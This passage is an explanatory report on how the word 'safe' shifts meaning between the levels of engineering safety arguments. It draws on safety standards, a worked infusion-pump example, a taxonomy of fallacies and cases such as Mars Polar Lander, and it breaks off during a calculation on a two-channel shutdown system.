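# Equivocation on the word "safe" in safety arguments

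## Safety arguments and the basic vocabulary of risk

A safety argument is a structured set of claims, reasons and evidence meant to show that something is acceptably safe. Engineers write such arguments for aircraft, nuclear plants and railways, and in recent years AI developers have written some for their models. The word "safe" can change meaning within the argument. In the conclusion it means a low risk of harm, but in a supporting claim it may mean that a part is reliable or that testers found no faults. Logicians call it equivocation when an argument uses one word in two senses and looks valid only because nobody has distinguished them. To catch it, a reader has to know how safety arguments are structured and how engineers and their standards define a few ordinary-looking words, including "safety".

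### Who writes a safety case, and who judges it

A safety case is the safety argument for a given system and use, together with its evidence and documents. *ACCESS* (Wei, Foster and colleagues, 2024), a paper on organising engineering work around such cases, lists aviation, nuclear power, transport, healthcare and defence among the industries where certification increasingly requires one. Much of the literature instead uses the broader term "assurance case", which covers arguments of the same form about any critical property, such as safety or security.

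Older methods of assurance had no explicit argument. *The Interpretation and Evaluation of Assurance Cases* (Rushby, 2015) describes how industries first investigated accidents, drew up practices to prevent a repeat, and took documented use of those practices as assurance. Later guidelines set objectives instead. DO-178C, which covers software on commercial aircraft, has 71 objectives for the most critical software, but it doesn't explicitly explain why meeting them is enough. A safety case has to provide that explanation, and someone then has to evaluate it.

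The developer's staff usually write the safety case. In the typical sequence that Wei and colleagues describe, system engineers define what the system must do, and safety engineers analyse what could go wrong and derive safety goals and safety requirements. Designers respond with limits on failure rates, or with measures such as redundancy and monitoring. The safety case draws on documents from each step. Before certification, assessors, who are often independent, evaluate whether the safety case is coherent and convincing.

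For road vehicles, the outside assessors include certification agencies and type approval authorities, as Loba, Salem and colleagues (2025) note in *Toward a Harmonized Approach*, a paper on safety arguments for automated vehicles. They also note that these assessors lack the unwritten knowledge of the organisation's concepts, terms and abbreviations that the people who build the argument have, and they want a separate part of the argument to spell it out. Rushby has a similar worry about large cases with many authors, where whoever defines a subclaim and whoever relies on it elsewhere must understand it in the same way.

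### Claims, subclaims and evidence

The top-level claim of a safety argument is its overall conclusion. It is supported by subclaims, which may rest on further subclaims, and the lowest subclaims rest on evidence such as test results, analyses, and inspection records. Each step needs a reason why the subclaims or evidence are enough to support the claim above them.

Gleirscher and Kugele (2019), in *Assurance of System Safety*, a survey of patterns in safety design and argument, use a mobile robot in a warehouse as their example. It might collide with obstacles, fall down the stairs or drop valuables. A three-level argument for such a robot could run as follows (the details are invented):

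- **Top-level claim:** the robot, in daily use at this warehouse, is acceptably safe.
- **Subclaims:** the safety engineers have identified all the robot's significant hazards; the robot stops before it reaches a person in its path; it does not drive over the edge of a staircase.
- **Evidence:** the record of the hazard analysis, which lists collisions and falls as the only significant hazards; the results of 500 braking trials with a dummy; the results of trials at the top of the stairs.

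The trials support the subclaims about stopping and stairs, and the subclaims jointly support the claim about the robot in its warehouse. None of these steps is a proof, because five hundred good stops only make the next one likely, and the engineers may have overlooked a hazard. Rushby calls such steps inductive, as opposed to deductive steps, where true premises guarantee the conclusion. He also shows how easily a step can depend on an unstated assumption. For example, an engineer may argue that part of an aircraft is safe because it is safe in the air, on the ground and in transition between the two. The conclusion follows only if the aircraft has no other mode of operation.

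The top-level claim also varies with the kind of case. According to Rushby, an assurance case for software generally ends in a claim of correctness, meaning that the code meets the system requirements. A case for a whole system ends in a claim of safety, or of the absence of some specific harm. Readers of a document labelled "assurance case" should check which kind it is.

Two graphical notations are widely used. Researchers at the University of York developed Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), in which claims appear as "goals" and references to evidence as "solutions". The consultancy Adelard developed Claims-Arguments-Evidence (CAE), which is named after its elements and comes with standard building blocks for single steps. The two differ mostly in the shapes of the boxes and the direction of the arrows, though CAE puts more emphasis on the written justification for each step and GSN on a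 structure that is clear from the diagram. In both, the text inside the boxes is ordinary prose. Loba and colleagues count this freedom as an advantage of GSN, and for many purposes it is, but it also means that a reader cannot tell from the diagram alone whether "safe" in one box means the same as "safe" in the box above.

### Harm, hazard and risk

*Safety aspects* (2014), better known as Guide 51, advises people who write standards on how to deal with safety. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) published it. It defines *harm* as injury or damage to people's health, or damage to property or the environment. For example, a worker's broken ankle after a collision with the robot is harm.

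A *hazard* is a state of a system that can lead to harm under some conditions in its environment. For example, the robot moving too fast to stop within the distance it can see ahead is a hazard, even though nobody gets hurt unless a person is in its way. Guide 51 defines the term more loosely as a "potential source of harm", which would also cover the robot's sharp corners. Gleirscher and Kugele treat "hazard" and "risk" as synonyms to keep their survey simple. This report keeps them separate because the same hazard can carry very different risks in different places.

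*Risk* is the combination of how likely harm is and how severe it would be. ISO/IEC break the likelihood down into exposure to the hazard, the occurrence of a hazardous event, and the possibility of avoiding or limiting the harm. Some invented figures show how these work together. Suppose that people step into the robot's path 200 times a year, that the robot fails to stop on one such occasion in 10,000, and that the person jumps clear in three cases out of four. The expected number of collisions is then

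200 × 1/10,000 × 1/4 = 0.005 per year,

or one in 200 years. Severity comes on top of that, and depends on the robot's weight and speed. Now move the robot to a busier warehouse, where people cross its path 20,000 times a year. With the other figures unchanged, the expected rate is one collision every two years, and nothing about the robot is different.

Engineers often combine likelihood and severity by placing each risk in a matrix with a few grades of each. The older method multiplies them to get an expected loss. Abraham de Moivre defined risk this way in 1711, according to the textbook chapter *Definitions and Terminology*. Multiplication needs a common scale for severity, and it hides differences that people may care about. For example, a one-in-a-thousand chance of losing €1,000 and a one-in-a-million chance of losing €1 million both have an expected loss of €1.

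### Fault, failure and reliability

A *fault* is a defect in an item. A *failure* is the event in which the item does not deliver its specified function. A crack in a robot's brake disc is a fault. If the robot gets the command to brake and keeps rolling, that is a failure. A fault can exist for years before it causes a failure, and may never cause one.

Gleirscher and Kugele distinguish random from systematic faults. Random faults arise in physical parts through ageing, degradation or electromagnetic radiation. Systematic faults come from development mistakes, such as an error in the specification, design or code. A mistake in the code is present in every copy of the software from the start. According to a widespread view, software behaves randomly only when its inputs do or when the electronics it runs on have a fault.

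*Reliability* is the probability that an item performs its specified function for a stated time under stated conditions. If *T* is the time of the first failure, reliability over a period *t* is

R(t) = P(T > t).

A robot with a reliability of 0.99 over an eight-hour shift will, on average, complete 99 out of 100 shifts without a failure. Some engineers instead use "reliability" for the mean time to the first failure, or between failures, which is a related quantity but is measured in hours rather than as a probability.

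Much depends on the word "specified" in the definition above. Gleirscher and Kugele point out that a mobile robot may kill someone without any component failing, for instance because it has no function for stopping early when an obstacle is moving. They admit that whether this is a fault depends on whether a missing feature counts as a systematic fault. Under the definition, it is not a failure if nobody specified the feature, even though the person is killed.

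### Requirement, verification and validation

A *requirement* is a statement of what an item must do or a limit it must stay within, such as "the robot shall stop within half a metre of detecting a person".

*Verification* checks an item against its requirements. An engineer who measures the robot's stopping distance and compares it with the half-metre requirement is verifying. *Validation* checks whether the item, or the requirement itself, is right for its intended use. To validate the half-metre requirement, the engineer might watch staff come round blind corners with trolleys and see whether that distance keeps the robot from touching them.

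The meaning of "validation" is less settled than that of "verification". Wei and colleagues stress that the physical system has to behave as the model on paper predicts. ISO/IEC apply the word to measures that reduce risk, and want standards to include guidance on testing whether those measures are effective. Both uses involve a comparison with something outside the specification.

Software can satisfy its requirements completely and still contribute to an accident if the requirements are wrong. Rushby wrote in 2015 that investigators had traced no serious aeroplane incident to faulty software, but had traced some to faulty requirements for systems implemented in software.

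### How three standards define safety

The third edition of ISO/IEC Guide 51, published in 2014 and still the most recent in August 2026, defines safety as "freedom from risk which is not tolerable". Tolerable risk is the level of risk that people accept in a given context, based on the current values of society. The guide's first edition had a similar definition of safety, "freedom from unacceptable risk of harm".

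IEC 61508 is the general standard for electrical, electronic and programmable systems that carry out safety functions, such as an automatic shutdown in a chemical plant. Its vocabulary, IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2010), defines safety as "freedom from unacceptable risk", a definition taken from the 1999 edition of Guide 51. The 2010 text stands until the third edition is published. IEC's 2025 draft of that edition refers to the 2014 guide instead, and voting on the final text is due to close on 13 November 2026, according to the schedule for IEC's third edition. If the definition's wording changes to match the newer guide, the change will have little effect, because ISO/IEC treat "acceptable" and "tolerable" as synonyms.

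ISO 26262 covers electrical and electronic systems in road vehicles. The current second edition of its vocabulary, ISO's *Road vehicles* (2018), defines safety as the "absence of unreasonable risk". It explains unreasonable risk, in the wording that Loba and colleagues quote, as risk "judged to be unacceptable in a certain context according to valid societal moral concepts".

So the adjective changes from standard to standard and the noun stays the same. All three define safety by risk, and each compares that risk with what people accept in some context. None of them requires that a safe thing have no hazards. ISO/IEC call it a misunderstanding to take "safe" to mean protection from all hazards, and advise writers of standards to replace the word wherever they can with something more exact, such as "slip resistant" for a floor covering. (Guide 51 is not perfectly uniform itself. The same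 passage explains "safe" as protection from *recognized* hazards that are likely to cause harm, whereas the formal definition has no such restriction and would count a hazard that nobody had noticed.)

The meaning of "safety" may change completely in combinations such as "safety belt" or "functional safety", according to a note in the *safety* entry of Electropedia, IEC's online vocabulary. In IEC 61508, functional safety is only the part of overall safety that depends on the correct functioning of the safety-related systems and other risk reduction measures. A case for functional safety is therefore narrower than a case for safety. In computer science, a "safety property" of a program states that something bad will never happen, a usage that goes back to Leslie Lamport in 1977. This definition does not involve probability or severity, and the bad thing need not hurt anyone.

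For a safety case that adopts any of the three definitions, the consequence is that its top-level claim is a claim about risk. Loba and colleagues draw it for road vehicles: since safety there means the absence of unreasonable risk, the argument has to start from residual risk, the risk that remains after the protective measures are in place. Written out, "the robot is safe in this warehouse" becomes

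risk of harm from the robot in this warehouse ≤ level of risk that people accept there.

The sign should be read loosely, because risk has two components, and people may accept a small chance of a bruise but not the same chance of a death. The accepted level can also change. ISO/IEC call for reviewing it, in particular when better technology or knowledge makes improvements affordable, so a claim that was true at certification can become false even if the robot hasn't changed. The 500 braking trials provide evidence about only one factor in the comparison, the chance that the robot fails to stop. How often people cross its path, how badly a collision would hurt them and how much risk they accept have to be established separately.

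## How a word can change meaning between levels of an argument

In the warehouse example, the gap between 500 braking trials and a low risk of harm is easy to see because each claim describes what the robot does. The gap is much harder to see when every claim just calls something "safe", as in the invented argument below about a hospital infusion pump. This machine pushes a drug into a patient's vein at a rate a nurse enters on a keypad.

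### The pump argument, premise by premise

Read from the evidence upwards, the manufacturer's safety case has three lines:

1. The tests showed that the dosing software is safe.
2. So the dosing software is safe.
3. So the pump is safe on the ward.

This sounds fine, if a little repetitive. But three people wrote it, and they give different answers when someone asks what they meant.

| Writer | What the writer calls safe | What the writer means by "safe" |
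|---|---|---|
| Tester | The dosing software | The tests found no faults in it |
| Software engineer | The dosing software | It meets its requirements |
| Safety manager | The pump on the ward | The risk from overdoses is no higher than the hospital accepts |

Write N for "the tests found no faults in it", M for "it meets its requirements" and L for "its risk is no higher than the hospital accepts". The argument is then

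N(software), so M(software), so L(pump on the ward).

Each line uses a different predicate, so nothing connects one line to the next. When all three lines used the word "safe", the step from the tests to the software looked like repeating the same claim, and the step from the software to the ward needed only the platitude that a pump with safe software is safe.

Each step now fails in cases that are easy to describe. Suppose the testers ran 2,000 test cases but never changed the rate while the pump was giving an extra dose. If the software mishandles only that situation, N is true and M is false. The missing premise is that *these tests would very probably have revealed any breach of a requirement*.

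Now suppose the software meets every requirement, including the one to deliver whatever rate the nurse enters. Nurses on the ward enter a rate 20,000 times a year, and once in 10,000 entries somebody misplaces the decimal point and enters ten times the prescribed rate. That makes

20,000 × 1/10,000 = 2

tenfold overdoses a year, unless a colleague notices in time. The software has not failed, because it did what the specification asked. M is true, and L is false if the hospital accepts fewer than two such overdoses a year. What this step lacks is the premise that *if the dosing software meets its requirements, the risk from overdoses on this ward is no higher than the hospital accepts*. That premise is about keypads, nurses, patients and drugs as well as software. (A later section tries to supply both premises.)

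This is the standard pattern of equivocation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fallacies* illustrates it with an old argument that death is happiness because each is "the end of life". In one premise "end" means the point where life stops, and in the other it means life's purpose. *Specifying*, a textbook chapter on clarifying arguments, gives two ways to rewrite such an argument. A reader can choose the meaning that makes each premise plausible, but then the conclusion usually doesn't follow. Or the reader can keep one meaning throughout, which makes the argument valid but usually makes a premise absurd.

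The rewriting with N, M and L kept the premises plausible. The alternative is to give "safe" one meaning in all three lines. If it means low risk on the ward, the tester's line is false, because running software on a bench doesn't measure risk on a ward. If it means "the tests found no faults", the tester's line is true, but the conclusion is only that the tests found no faults in the pump, and the hospital wanted to know about overdoses.

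An engineer might reply that no safety argument is deductively valid anyway, so "it doesn't follow" is a cheap complaint. There is something to this, since N can make L more likely without guaranteeing it. But then the reader needs to know how much more likely, and the shared word hides that. Suppose that, given the test results, the engineers are 95% confident that the software meets its requirements. Suppose also that, if it does, they are 60% confident that the ward's risk is acceptable. The argument then supports L only to the extent of

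P(M and L | N) = P(M | N) × P(L | M and N) = 0.95 × 0.60 = 0.57.

The probability of L is at least 0.57, because L could also be true while M is false. A reader who sees "safe" at every level is likely to apply the 95% directly to the top-level claim.

### A change of property and a change of subject

The step from the tests to the requirements changes only the property being claimed, since both claims are about the dosing software. The step from the software to the ward changes the property from "meets its requirements" to "low risk", and also changes the subject from the software to a pump used by nurses.

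The subject can also change on its own. Suppose the manufacturer has good evidence that the pump is low risk on an adult ward and concludes that it is low risk in a neonatal unit. "Low risk" means the same in both claims, but a dosing error that an adult would hardly notice could kill a premature baby. In the notation above, a change of property replaces the predicate, and a change of subject replaces the term in brackets. To justify a change of property, the manufacturer needs evidence that software with one characteristic also has the other, while a change of subject requires evidence that the two wards are alike in the ways that affect the risk.

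*Specifying* makes a similar distinction for ambiguous words. A word is lexically ambiguous when it has more than one definition. For example, a university reported that its libraries had grown from 4,000,000 to 5,000,000 volumes in four years, an increase of 25%. According to a remark overheard in the stacks, the library had begun counting free government publications as volumes during that time. If so, both totals could be accurate and the growth rate could still be meaningless.

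A word is referentially ambiguous when it could refer to more than one thing. The oracle at Delphi told King Croesus that he would destroy a mighty kingdom if he went to war with Cyrus, and the kingdom turned out to be his own. In a safety case, "the pump" may mean the prototype on the tester's bench, the product line, or the machine beside a particular bed.

In the pump argument, though, the subject changes openly, from "the dosing software" in one line to "the pump" in the next. Neither noun changes what it refers to, so the change of subject is not itself an equivocation, strictly speaking. Repeating the word "safe" in both lines only makes the change easier to miss.

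### Why the shift is easy to miss

The senses of "safe" are easier to confuse than the two senses of "bank" (a river bank and a savings bank) because they are more closely related. Aristotle described this pattern using the word "healthy". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ambiguity* (2011) quotes his remark that everything healthy is related to health, but in different ways, such as by preserving it, producing it or being a symptom of it. For example, a healthy person has health, a healthy diet promotes it, and a healthy urine sample is a sign of it.

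"Safe" works much the same way. The ward is safe in the primary sense, because that is where patients can be harmed. Software that meets its requirements is called safe because it contributes to the ward's safety, and a clean test report is called safe because it is a sign of that safety. All three uses are good English, and each writer of the pump argument could defend their own.

One could dispute that these are separate meanings. Fauconnier and Turner, as quoted in a reader's notes on *Conceptual Blending and the Mind's Hidden Complexities* (2002), compare "the child is safe", "the beach is safe" and "the shovel is safe". In their view, the word prompts people to imagine a danger that suits the noun and the context, rather than assigning a property. On that account, "safe" may have one very general meaning that context makes specific.

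The usual tests for ambiguity give mixed results for "safe". One test is to apply a word once to two things and see whether the sentence sounds like a joke. "The colours and the feathers are light" does, because "light" means "not dark" for the colours and "not heavy" for the feathers. "The ward and the software are safe" sounds normal, which counts against an ambiguity. Aristotle's test is to look for a single definition that covers both uses and to infer an ambiguity only if none can be found. By this test "safe" looks ambiguous, since no natural definition covers both a low risk of overdose and a test report without faults. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy advises care with all such tests, partly because competent speakers may miss a subtle difference in meaning.

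It makes little difference to a safety argument whether "safe" has several meanings or one broad one. *Specifying* shows this with an argument it attributes to Plato: nobody who knows that something is evil wants to do it; to do wrong is evil; so nobody who knows that something is wrong wants to do it. "Wrong" may well have a single broad meaning here, but the premise that wrongdoing is evil is convincing only if one thinks of terrible wrongs, while the conclusion also covers white lies and jaywalking. The chapter reasonably counts this as equivocation. A safety argument fails in the same way if a reader interprets "safe" one way to accept a premise and another way to accept the conclusion.

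### Mistakes that resemble equivocation

Equivocation differs from ambiguity in being a defect of an argument rather than of an expression. If a brochure calls the pump "safe" without making clear what that means, the brochure is ambiguous, but it contains no inference that could go wrong. Conversely, every line of an equivocating argument may be clear in its own context. The tester's colleagues all know what "safe" means in a test report, and the problem arises when someone copies the sentence into the safety case, where the word has a different meaning.

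Vagueness is the lack of a sharp boundary. If the hospital's policy is that there should be "few" overdoses, staff can disagree over whether two a year is few, and setting a number would settle the disagreement. A number would not fix the pump argument, because even if the hospital set its limit at exactly 0.1 overdoses a year, the test report would still be about software faults.

Fallacious composition is inferring that a system has a property because its parts have it, without considering how the parts interact. Suppose the pump's motor and its alarm each meet their requirements on battery power, and the manufacturer concludes that the whole pump does too. If the two together draw more current than the battery can supply, the pump stops, and the conclusion is wrong even though "meets its requirements" meant the same thing throughout. The step from the software to the ward is partly the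 same fallacy, because it leaves out how the software and the nurses interact, and better wording alone would not fix that.

An argument from ignorance supports a claim by pointing to the lack of evidence against it. Such arguments are often good. *Formal Assurance Arguments*, Graydon's survey of proposals to put assurance arguments into symbolic logic, gives the example of a householder who looks in her garage, sees no car and concludes that there is none. We should believe her to the degree that her search was adequate. Likewise, the step from the tests to the requirements depends on how adequate the tests were. An equivocation on "safe" can hide a weak argument from ignorance because "the tests showed that the software is safe", unlike "we found no faults, so there are none", doesn't prompt readers to ask how hard the testers looked.

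Writers sometimes leave out a premise because it is obvious. "The pump has no power, so it is not delivering the drug" assumes that a pump needs power to deliver a drug, and it would be pedantic to say so. A writer can check whether a premise is obvious by writing it down and showing it to readers with different jobs. If they all find it obvious, the writer was right to leave it out. But while some software engineers will accept without question that correct dosing software keeps the ward's risk acceptable, a nurse will have many counterexamples.

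These categories overlap, and the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that the classification of fallacies is in dispute. A reviewer doesn't need to settle that dispute, because rewriting each use of "safe" usually shows what kind of support is missing, and the fallacy's name matters less after that.

### The objection that engineers use a measurable stand-in

Engineers can reasonably reply that nobody can count overdoses on the ward before the pump is in use. They can count faults in a test run and check software against a specification, so they use those results as a stand-in. On this view they haven't confused anything, because everyone in the trade understands that "safe" is shorthand.

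A doctor who calls a urine sample healthy means that it is a sign of the patient's health. She isn't equivocating, because she can say what the sample indicates and has grounds for thinking that it does. Someone making a safety argument can likewise use a measurement as a stand-in for what they are claiming, provided they state the link between the two and have evidence that it holds in the case at hand.

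Stating the link is not enough. Graydon points out that someone can assert a rule such as "if reviewers have checked the code and it has passed its unit tests, it meets its deadlines". The rule is explicit and the conclusion follows from it, but the rule is bad because reading code and testing small pieces of it show little about how long the whole program takes to run. The same problem arises when a manufacturer writes "software that meets its requirements makes the pump low-risk on the ward" and supports this with the software test report, which is evidence about something else.

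Some philosophers make a broader version of the objection and hold that fallacies are mostly products of uncharitable reading. *Four Reasons There are No Fallacies?* rejects this view. The essay defines a fallacy as a mistake in reasoning that occurs with some frequency in real arguments and is characteristically deceptive, even if the arguer doesn't intend to deceive anyone. A reader can therefore find a fallacy in the argument for the pump's safety without suspecting its manufacturer of bad faith. Charity requires the reader to assume that the engineers had some linking premise in mind, but not that the premise is true or that the tester, the software engineer and the safety manager all had the same one.

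An engineer's response to the story of a nurse who typed 50 instead of 5 can show whether the engineer is using conformity to requirements as a stand-in for safety or has confused the two. An engineer who is using a stand-in will treat the story as evidence that it may be a poor one for this ward, while one who answers "but the software is safe" has confused the two meanings.

### Evidence from three real safety cases

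The best-known study relevant to how often real safety cases go wrong in this way is *A Taxonomy of Fallacies in System Safety Arguments*, which Greenwell, Knight and colleagues presented at a system safety conference in 2006. They found eight publicly available safety arguments and chose three that people without expert knowledge could follow. Two of the authors independently read each argument, marked reasoning that looked faulty and noted why. They then compared notes and agreed on which comments described real fallacies.

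The safety case with the most fallacies concerned a plan to reduce the minimum vertical distance between aircraft over Europe. The reviewers read only its nine pages of Goal Structuring Notation. Another case, 22 pages long, argued that a clay formation in Switzerland could safely hold radioactive waste for at least ten million years. The last was a preliminary study for a safety case covering all of European airspace, and the reviewers read two pages of diagrams from it.

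| Safety case | Language fallacies, reviewer A | Language fallacies, reviewer B | Language fallacies, combined | All fallacies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vertical separation | 2 | 2 | 4 | 29 |
| Waste repository | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Whole airspace | 2 | 6 | 6 | 14 |

The combined columns count a fallacy once if both reviewers found it, so in the whole-airspace case reviewer B found both of the language problems that reviewer A found, and four more. In the vertical-separation case, each reviewer flagged two ambiguous passages, with no overlap. Greenwell and colleagues suggest that the two had trouble agreeing on which language was ambiguous or misleading. A simpler explanation may also be that ambiguities are easy to miss. When two careful readers each find two different problems, there are probably others that neither found.

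Language problems make up 10 of the 45 fallacies, or 22%, but that figure doesn't measure how common equivocation is, because "fallacious use of language" is a wider category. Graydon, who went through the same tallies, describes all ten as ambiguity, and a passage can be ambiguous without any word changing meaning between two steps of the argument. The paper doesn't report how many of the ten involved such a change, or whether any of them involved the word "safe".

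The count of language problems could be too low as well as too high, because it leaves out some changes of property. In the vertical-separation case, four premises supported the claim that there was enough direct evidence that the design of the flight crew training was *valid*. Three of them stated only that the training programme's authors had *specified* various parts of it. This change of property is much like the one in the pump example, except that the two properties have different names. The reviewers treated it as evidence that didn't support its claim, a problem they counted under a separate heading, "using the wrong reasons". That heading accounts for 16 of the 29 fallacies in that case.

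The sample is also only three safety cases, and it was not random. The authors picked the cases for readability, two were preliminary, and the reviewers were testing their own hypothesis that fallacies are prevalent. They also did not count the sound steps, so there is no error rate per step. Three documents are enough to show that such defects occur in safety cases that organisations wrote for real projects, and that one competent reviewer can overlook what another flags, but not much more. The second finding matters to anyone who relies on a single reviewer.

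Greenwell and colleagues used this exercise and five general lists of fallacies to compile a taxonomy of 33 fallacies for people who write or review safety arguments. Equivocation is one of its five linguistic fallacies, along with ambiguity and vagueness. Two related fallacies are in other categories: arguing from ignorance is under unsupported assertions, and fallacious composition is under omission of key evidence. The taxonomy also includes a common change of subject called "oversimplification", which is the use of evidence from a model of a system's behaviour without showing that the model corresponds to the system. A manufacturer who tested the dosing software only on a simulated pump would have to show that the simulation corresponds to the real pump.

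The four-term fallacy is equivocation in a syllogism. Lander University's *Four Term Fallacy*, a page of course notes, treats the two as one fallacy under two names. A syllogism relates exactly three terms, and a word with two meanings adds a fourth. Suppose someone argues that safe software needs no second check by a nurse, that this software is safe, and that it therefore needs no second check by a nurse. If "safe" means "low risk on the ward" in the first premise and "without known faults" in the second, the argument has four terms and is not a syllogism.

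Greenwell and colleagues left out formal fallacies because purely deductive arguments can be checked mechanically. This reason doesn't quite work for the four-term fallacy. A proof checker will reject the argument if each meaning of "safe" has its own symbol, but then whoever chose the symbols has already spotted the equivocation. If both meanings share a symbol, the argument passes. Graydon demonstrates this with a short program that derives that the fictional Desert Bank is adjacent to a river from the premises that it is a bank and that banks are adjacent to rivers.

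## When "safe" means reliable

An engineer who calls a brake or a pump safe often means that it rarely fails, and may have years of failure records to support the claim. Those records can be the best evidence in the safety case, but they don't cover the injuries a machine can cause without failing.

### What each formula counts

If an item's failure rate is constant, a copy that has run for a year is no more likely to fail in the next hour than a new one. Its reliability over a period *t* is then

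R(t) = exp(−λt),

where λ is the failure rate. For the warehouse robot with a reliability of 0.99 over an eight-hour shift, λ is about 0.00126 per hour, or one failure in roughly 800 hours. Over a week of five shifts, its reliability is exp(−0.00126 × 40) ≈ 0.95.

Risk, if one multiplies likelihood by severity, is a sum over harmful outcomes:

risk = p₁s₁ + p₂s₂ + p₃s₃ + …

Each *p* is the probability of one harmful outcome during the period, and each *s* is its severity on a common scale, such as working days lost to injury.

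The first formula doesn't measure severity, so a robot that stops in an empty aisle and a robot that runs somebody over each count as one failure. The second formula doesn't depend on failure, so it also counts people the robot hurts while following its specification exactly.

Sorting the harmful outcomes by whether the robot failed during the shift shows how the two are related:

risk = (1 − R) × H_fail + R × H_ok.

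Here H_fail is the average harm in a shift with a failure and H_ok is the average harm in a shift without one. Suppose that these are 0.5 and 0.02 lost working days (invented figures). The risk per shift is

0.01 × 0.5 + 0.99 × 0.02 = 0.0248 days.

If the engineers make failures ten times rarer, the risk falls to 0.0205 days, a reduction of only 17%, because most of the harm occurs without a failure. If H_fail were 5 days instead of 0.5, the same improvement would cut the risk by 64%. If H_fail were smaller than H_ok, making the robot more reliable would make it more dangerous. Readers can get R from failure records, but they need other evidence for H_ok and H_fail.

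### Leveson's argument

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, is the best-known critic of treating reliability as safety. In *Engineering a Safer World* (2016), she concludes that high reliability is "neither necessary nor sufficient for safety". Something reliable but unsafe would show that it is not sufficient, and something safe but unreliable would show that it is not necessary. There are real examples of each, as well as of things that are both reliable and safe and things that are neither.

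| | Low risk of harm | High risk of harm |
|---|---|---|
| Reliable | Airliners of long-established design | The flight computer in the 1995 crash near Cali |
| Unreliable | The Deep Space 2 probes to Mars | Atlas F missiles |

The reliability approach has worked well for airliners. Leveson (2003), in *White Paper on Approaches to Safety Engineering*, describes how airliner engineers trace each hazard to components and give every component a reliability target, so that the whole aircraft meets the regulator's required failure rate. She thinks this works partly because the designs change slowly, which lets engineers learn from past accidents.

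The Cali crash shows what the approach can miss. The pilot of an American Airlines 757 asked for clearance to approach by way of a radio beacon called Rozo, which the chart identified by the letter R. He typed R into the flight computer, where it stood for a different beacon, Romeo, near Bogotá. The aircraft turned towards mountains. *Engineering a Safer World* lists seven ways to explain the mistake, from a rushed pilot to the lack of a single world standard for navigation databases, and a broken computer isn't one of them. (A single crash doesn't measure a risk, of course, but the mismatch was there for any crew that typed the letter on the chart.)

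Deep Space 2 was a pair of small probes sent to Mars in 1999 to test ten new technologies. Neither made contact after arrival. According to the *Report on the Loss of the Mars Polar Lander* (2000), by a review board at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, the project had cancelled a hard-impact test of the complete probe, and managers had knowingly accepted the risk. The probes were extremely unreliable, but they could not injure anyone because nobody was on Mars. Whether they were safe depends on what counts as harm, since Leveson's white paper also includes the loss of a mission among the losses that safety engineers should prevent.

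The Atlas F was an American nuclear missile. Within 18 months of the fleet of 71 becoming operational, four had blown up in their silos during tests, and few launches succeeded. Even here, reliability and safety were separate problems. Some launches failed because of ordinary defects, such as reversed gyroscopes and electrical plugs. But more reliable parts would not have saved one of the silos, which was destroyed because its designers had sized the lift's counterweights only for raising a fuelled missile and had not considered that the crew would have to lower it again after an exercise.

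Leveson's own example is simpler. Someone stands in a large deserted area, points a gun away from themselves and fires. With nobody around, the gun is both reliable and safe. If the same person does this in a crowded shopping mall, the risk rises although the gun is unchanged, as it did for the robot in the busier warehouse. In the formula above, R stays the same while H_ok rises from zero to several deaths. A gun that jams is less reliable, but in the mall it is safer than one that fires.

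Her example of a chemical plant shows that a whole system can be reliable and still unsafe. The plant very reliably produces chemicals, which is its purpose, while polluting everything around it. The example is meant to answer the objection that the gun is only a component and that the reliability of the whole system is what matters.

Writing "does not pollute" into the plant's specification would help, because every release would then count as a failure, and Leveson makes an exception for systems whose only goal is safety. But someone has to think of the constraint first, and she traces nearly all software-related accidents to wrong or incomplete requirements. The revised reliability figure would also still count a late delivery and a toxic cloud as one failure each. An engineer who leaves out the late deliveries and weights each cloud by the number of people it injures is calculating risk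 rather than reliability.

A less convincing example in the book is the capsizing of the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise*, in which 193 people died. Leveson writes that the people who made decisions about the ship, the harbour and the timetable each operated "reliably", given the information they had. The word is used loosely here, because nobody had specified a function for these people or counted their failures. The example supports a different and broader point, that sensible local decisions can add up to a disaster.

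### Mars Polar Lander

Leveson also writes that serious accidents have occurred while every component was functioning exactly as specified. Mars Polar Lander is a common example, but the investigation report supports it only with qualifications.

The lander's three legs unfolded about 1,500 metres above the surface. Each had a magnetic sensor to detect touchdown. The software read the sensors every 10 milliseconds, and two touchdown readings in a row from any one leg were enough to shut down the descent engines. The jolt of unfolding could briefly set off a sensor. In tests, these false signals typically lasted between 5 and 33 milliseconds, and any that lasted 20 or more were bound to produce two readings in a row. The software then stored "touchdown" for that leg. It could not act on the stored value until the radar detected an altitude of 40 metres, but nothing cleared the value before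 then, so the software would have cut the engines at that height. JPL calculated that the lander would have hit the ground at about 22 metres per second, instead of the planned 2.4.

On this account, the sensors behaved as they had in tests, and the engines responded to a command. Whether the software worked as specified depends on which specification one uses. The system requirements stated that the software must not begin to use the sensor data until the lander was 12 metres above the surface, which engineers later changed to 40. JPL found that they left this sentence out when they transferred the requirements to the software specification. The code appears to meet the software specification, including the instruction to declare a landing after two consecutive touchdown readings from a good sensor. But it was defective by the system requirements, and the board described the software as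 "not properly implemented". So someone who says that the components worked as specified should add "according to the software specification".

The early engine shutdown is also an inferred cause, because the lander sent no data during its descent. The board examined 33 possible failure modes and judged seven plausible. It found the evidence for an early shutdown compelling but could not rule out the others.

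The more useful part of the report for safety arguments describes the checks that the software passed. The software was designed to test each sensor at 40 metres and ignore any that already showed a touchdown. By then the false signal had ended, so the sensor would have looked healthy. Before launch, engineers had also tested the software with a failed sensor that was stuck on, and it had correctly ignored that sensor. This gave them some confidence that the software was working properly, but the danger came from sensors that had not failed. After the loss of another Mars spacecraft that September, more than 50 senior experts looked for ways the landing could go wrong, and their list included an early touchdown signal. After the contractor described the software's design and testing, they had no concerns about it.

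The lander shows only that well-behaved components don't guarantee a good outcome. The system as a whole was supposed to land and did not, so it was unreliable as well as lost. The chemical plant is still needed as an example of a system that is reliable but unsafe.

### A shutdown system with two channels

The word "reliable" can also be ambiguous. Suppose a chemical plant has an automatic shutdown system with two channels, each with its own pressure sensor. When the pressure becomes dangerous, each channel fails to detect it with probability 0.01. When the pressure fluctuates harmlessly, each channel signals for a shutdown with probability 0.05, an error engineers call a false trip. The channels err independently.

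The designers can let either channel shut down the plant, or require both to agree. If either can do it, the system misses a real demand only when both channels miss it:

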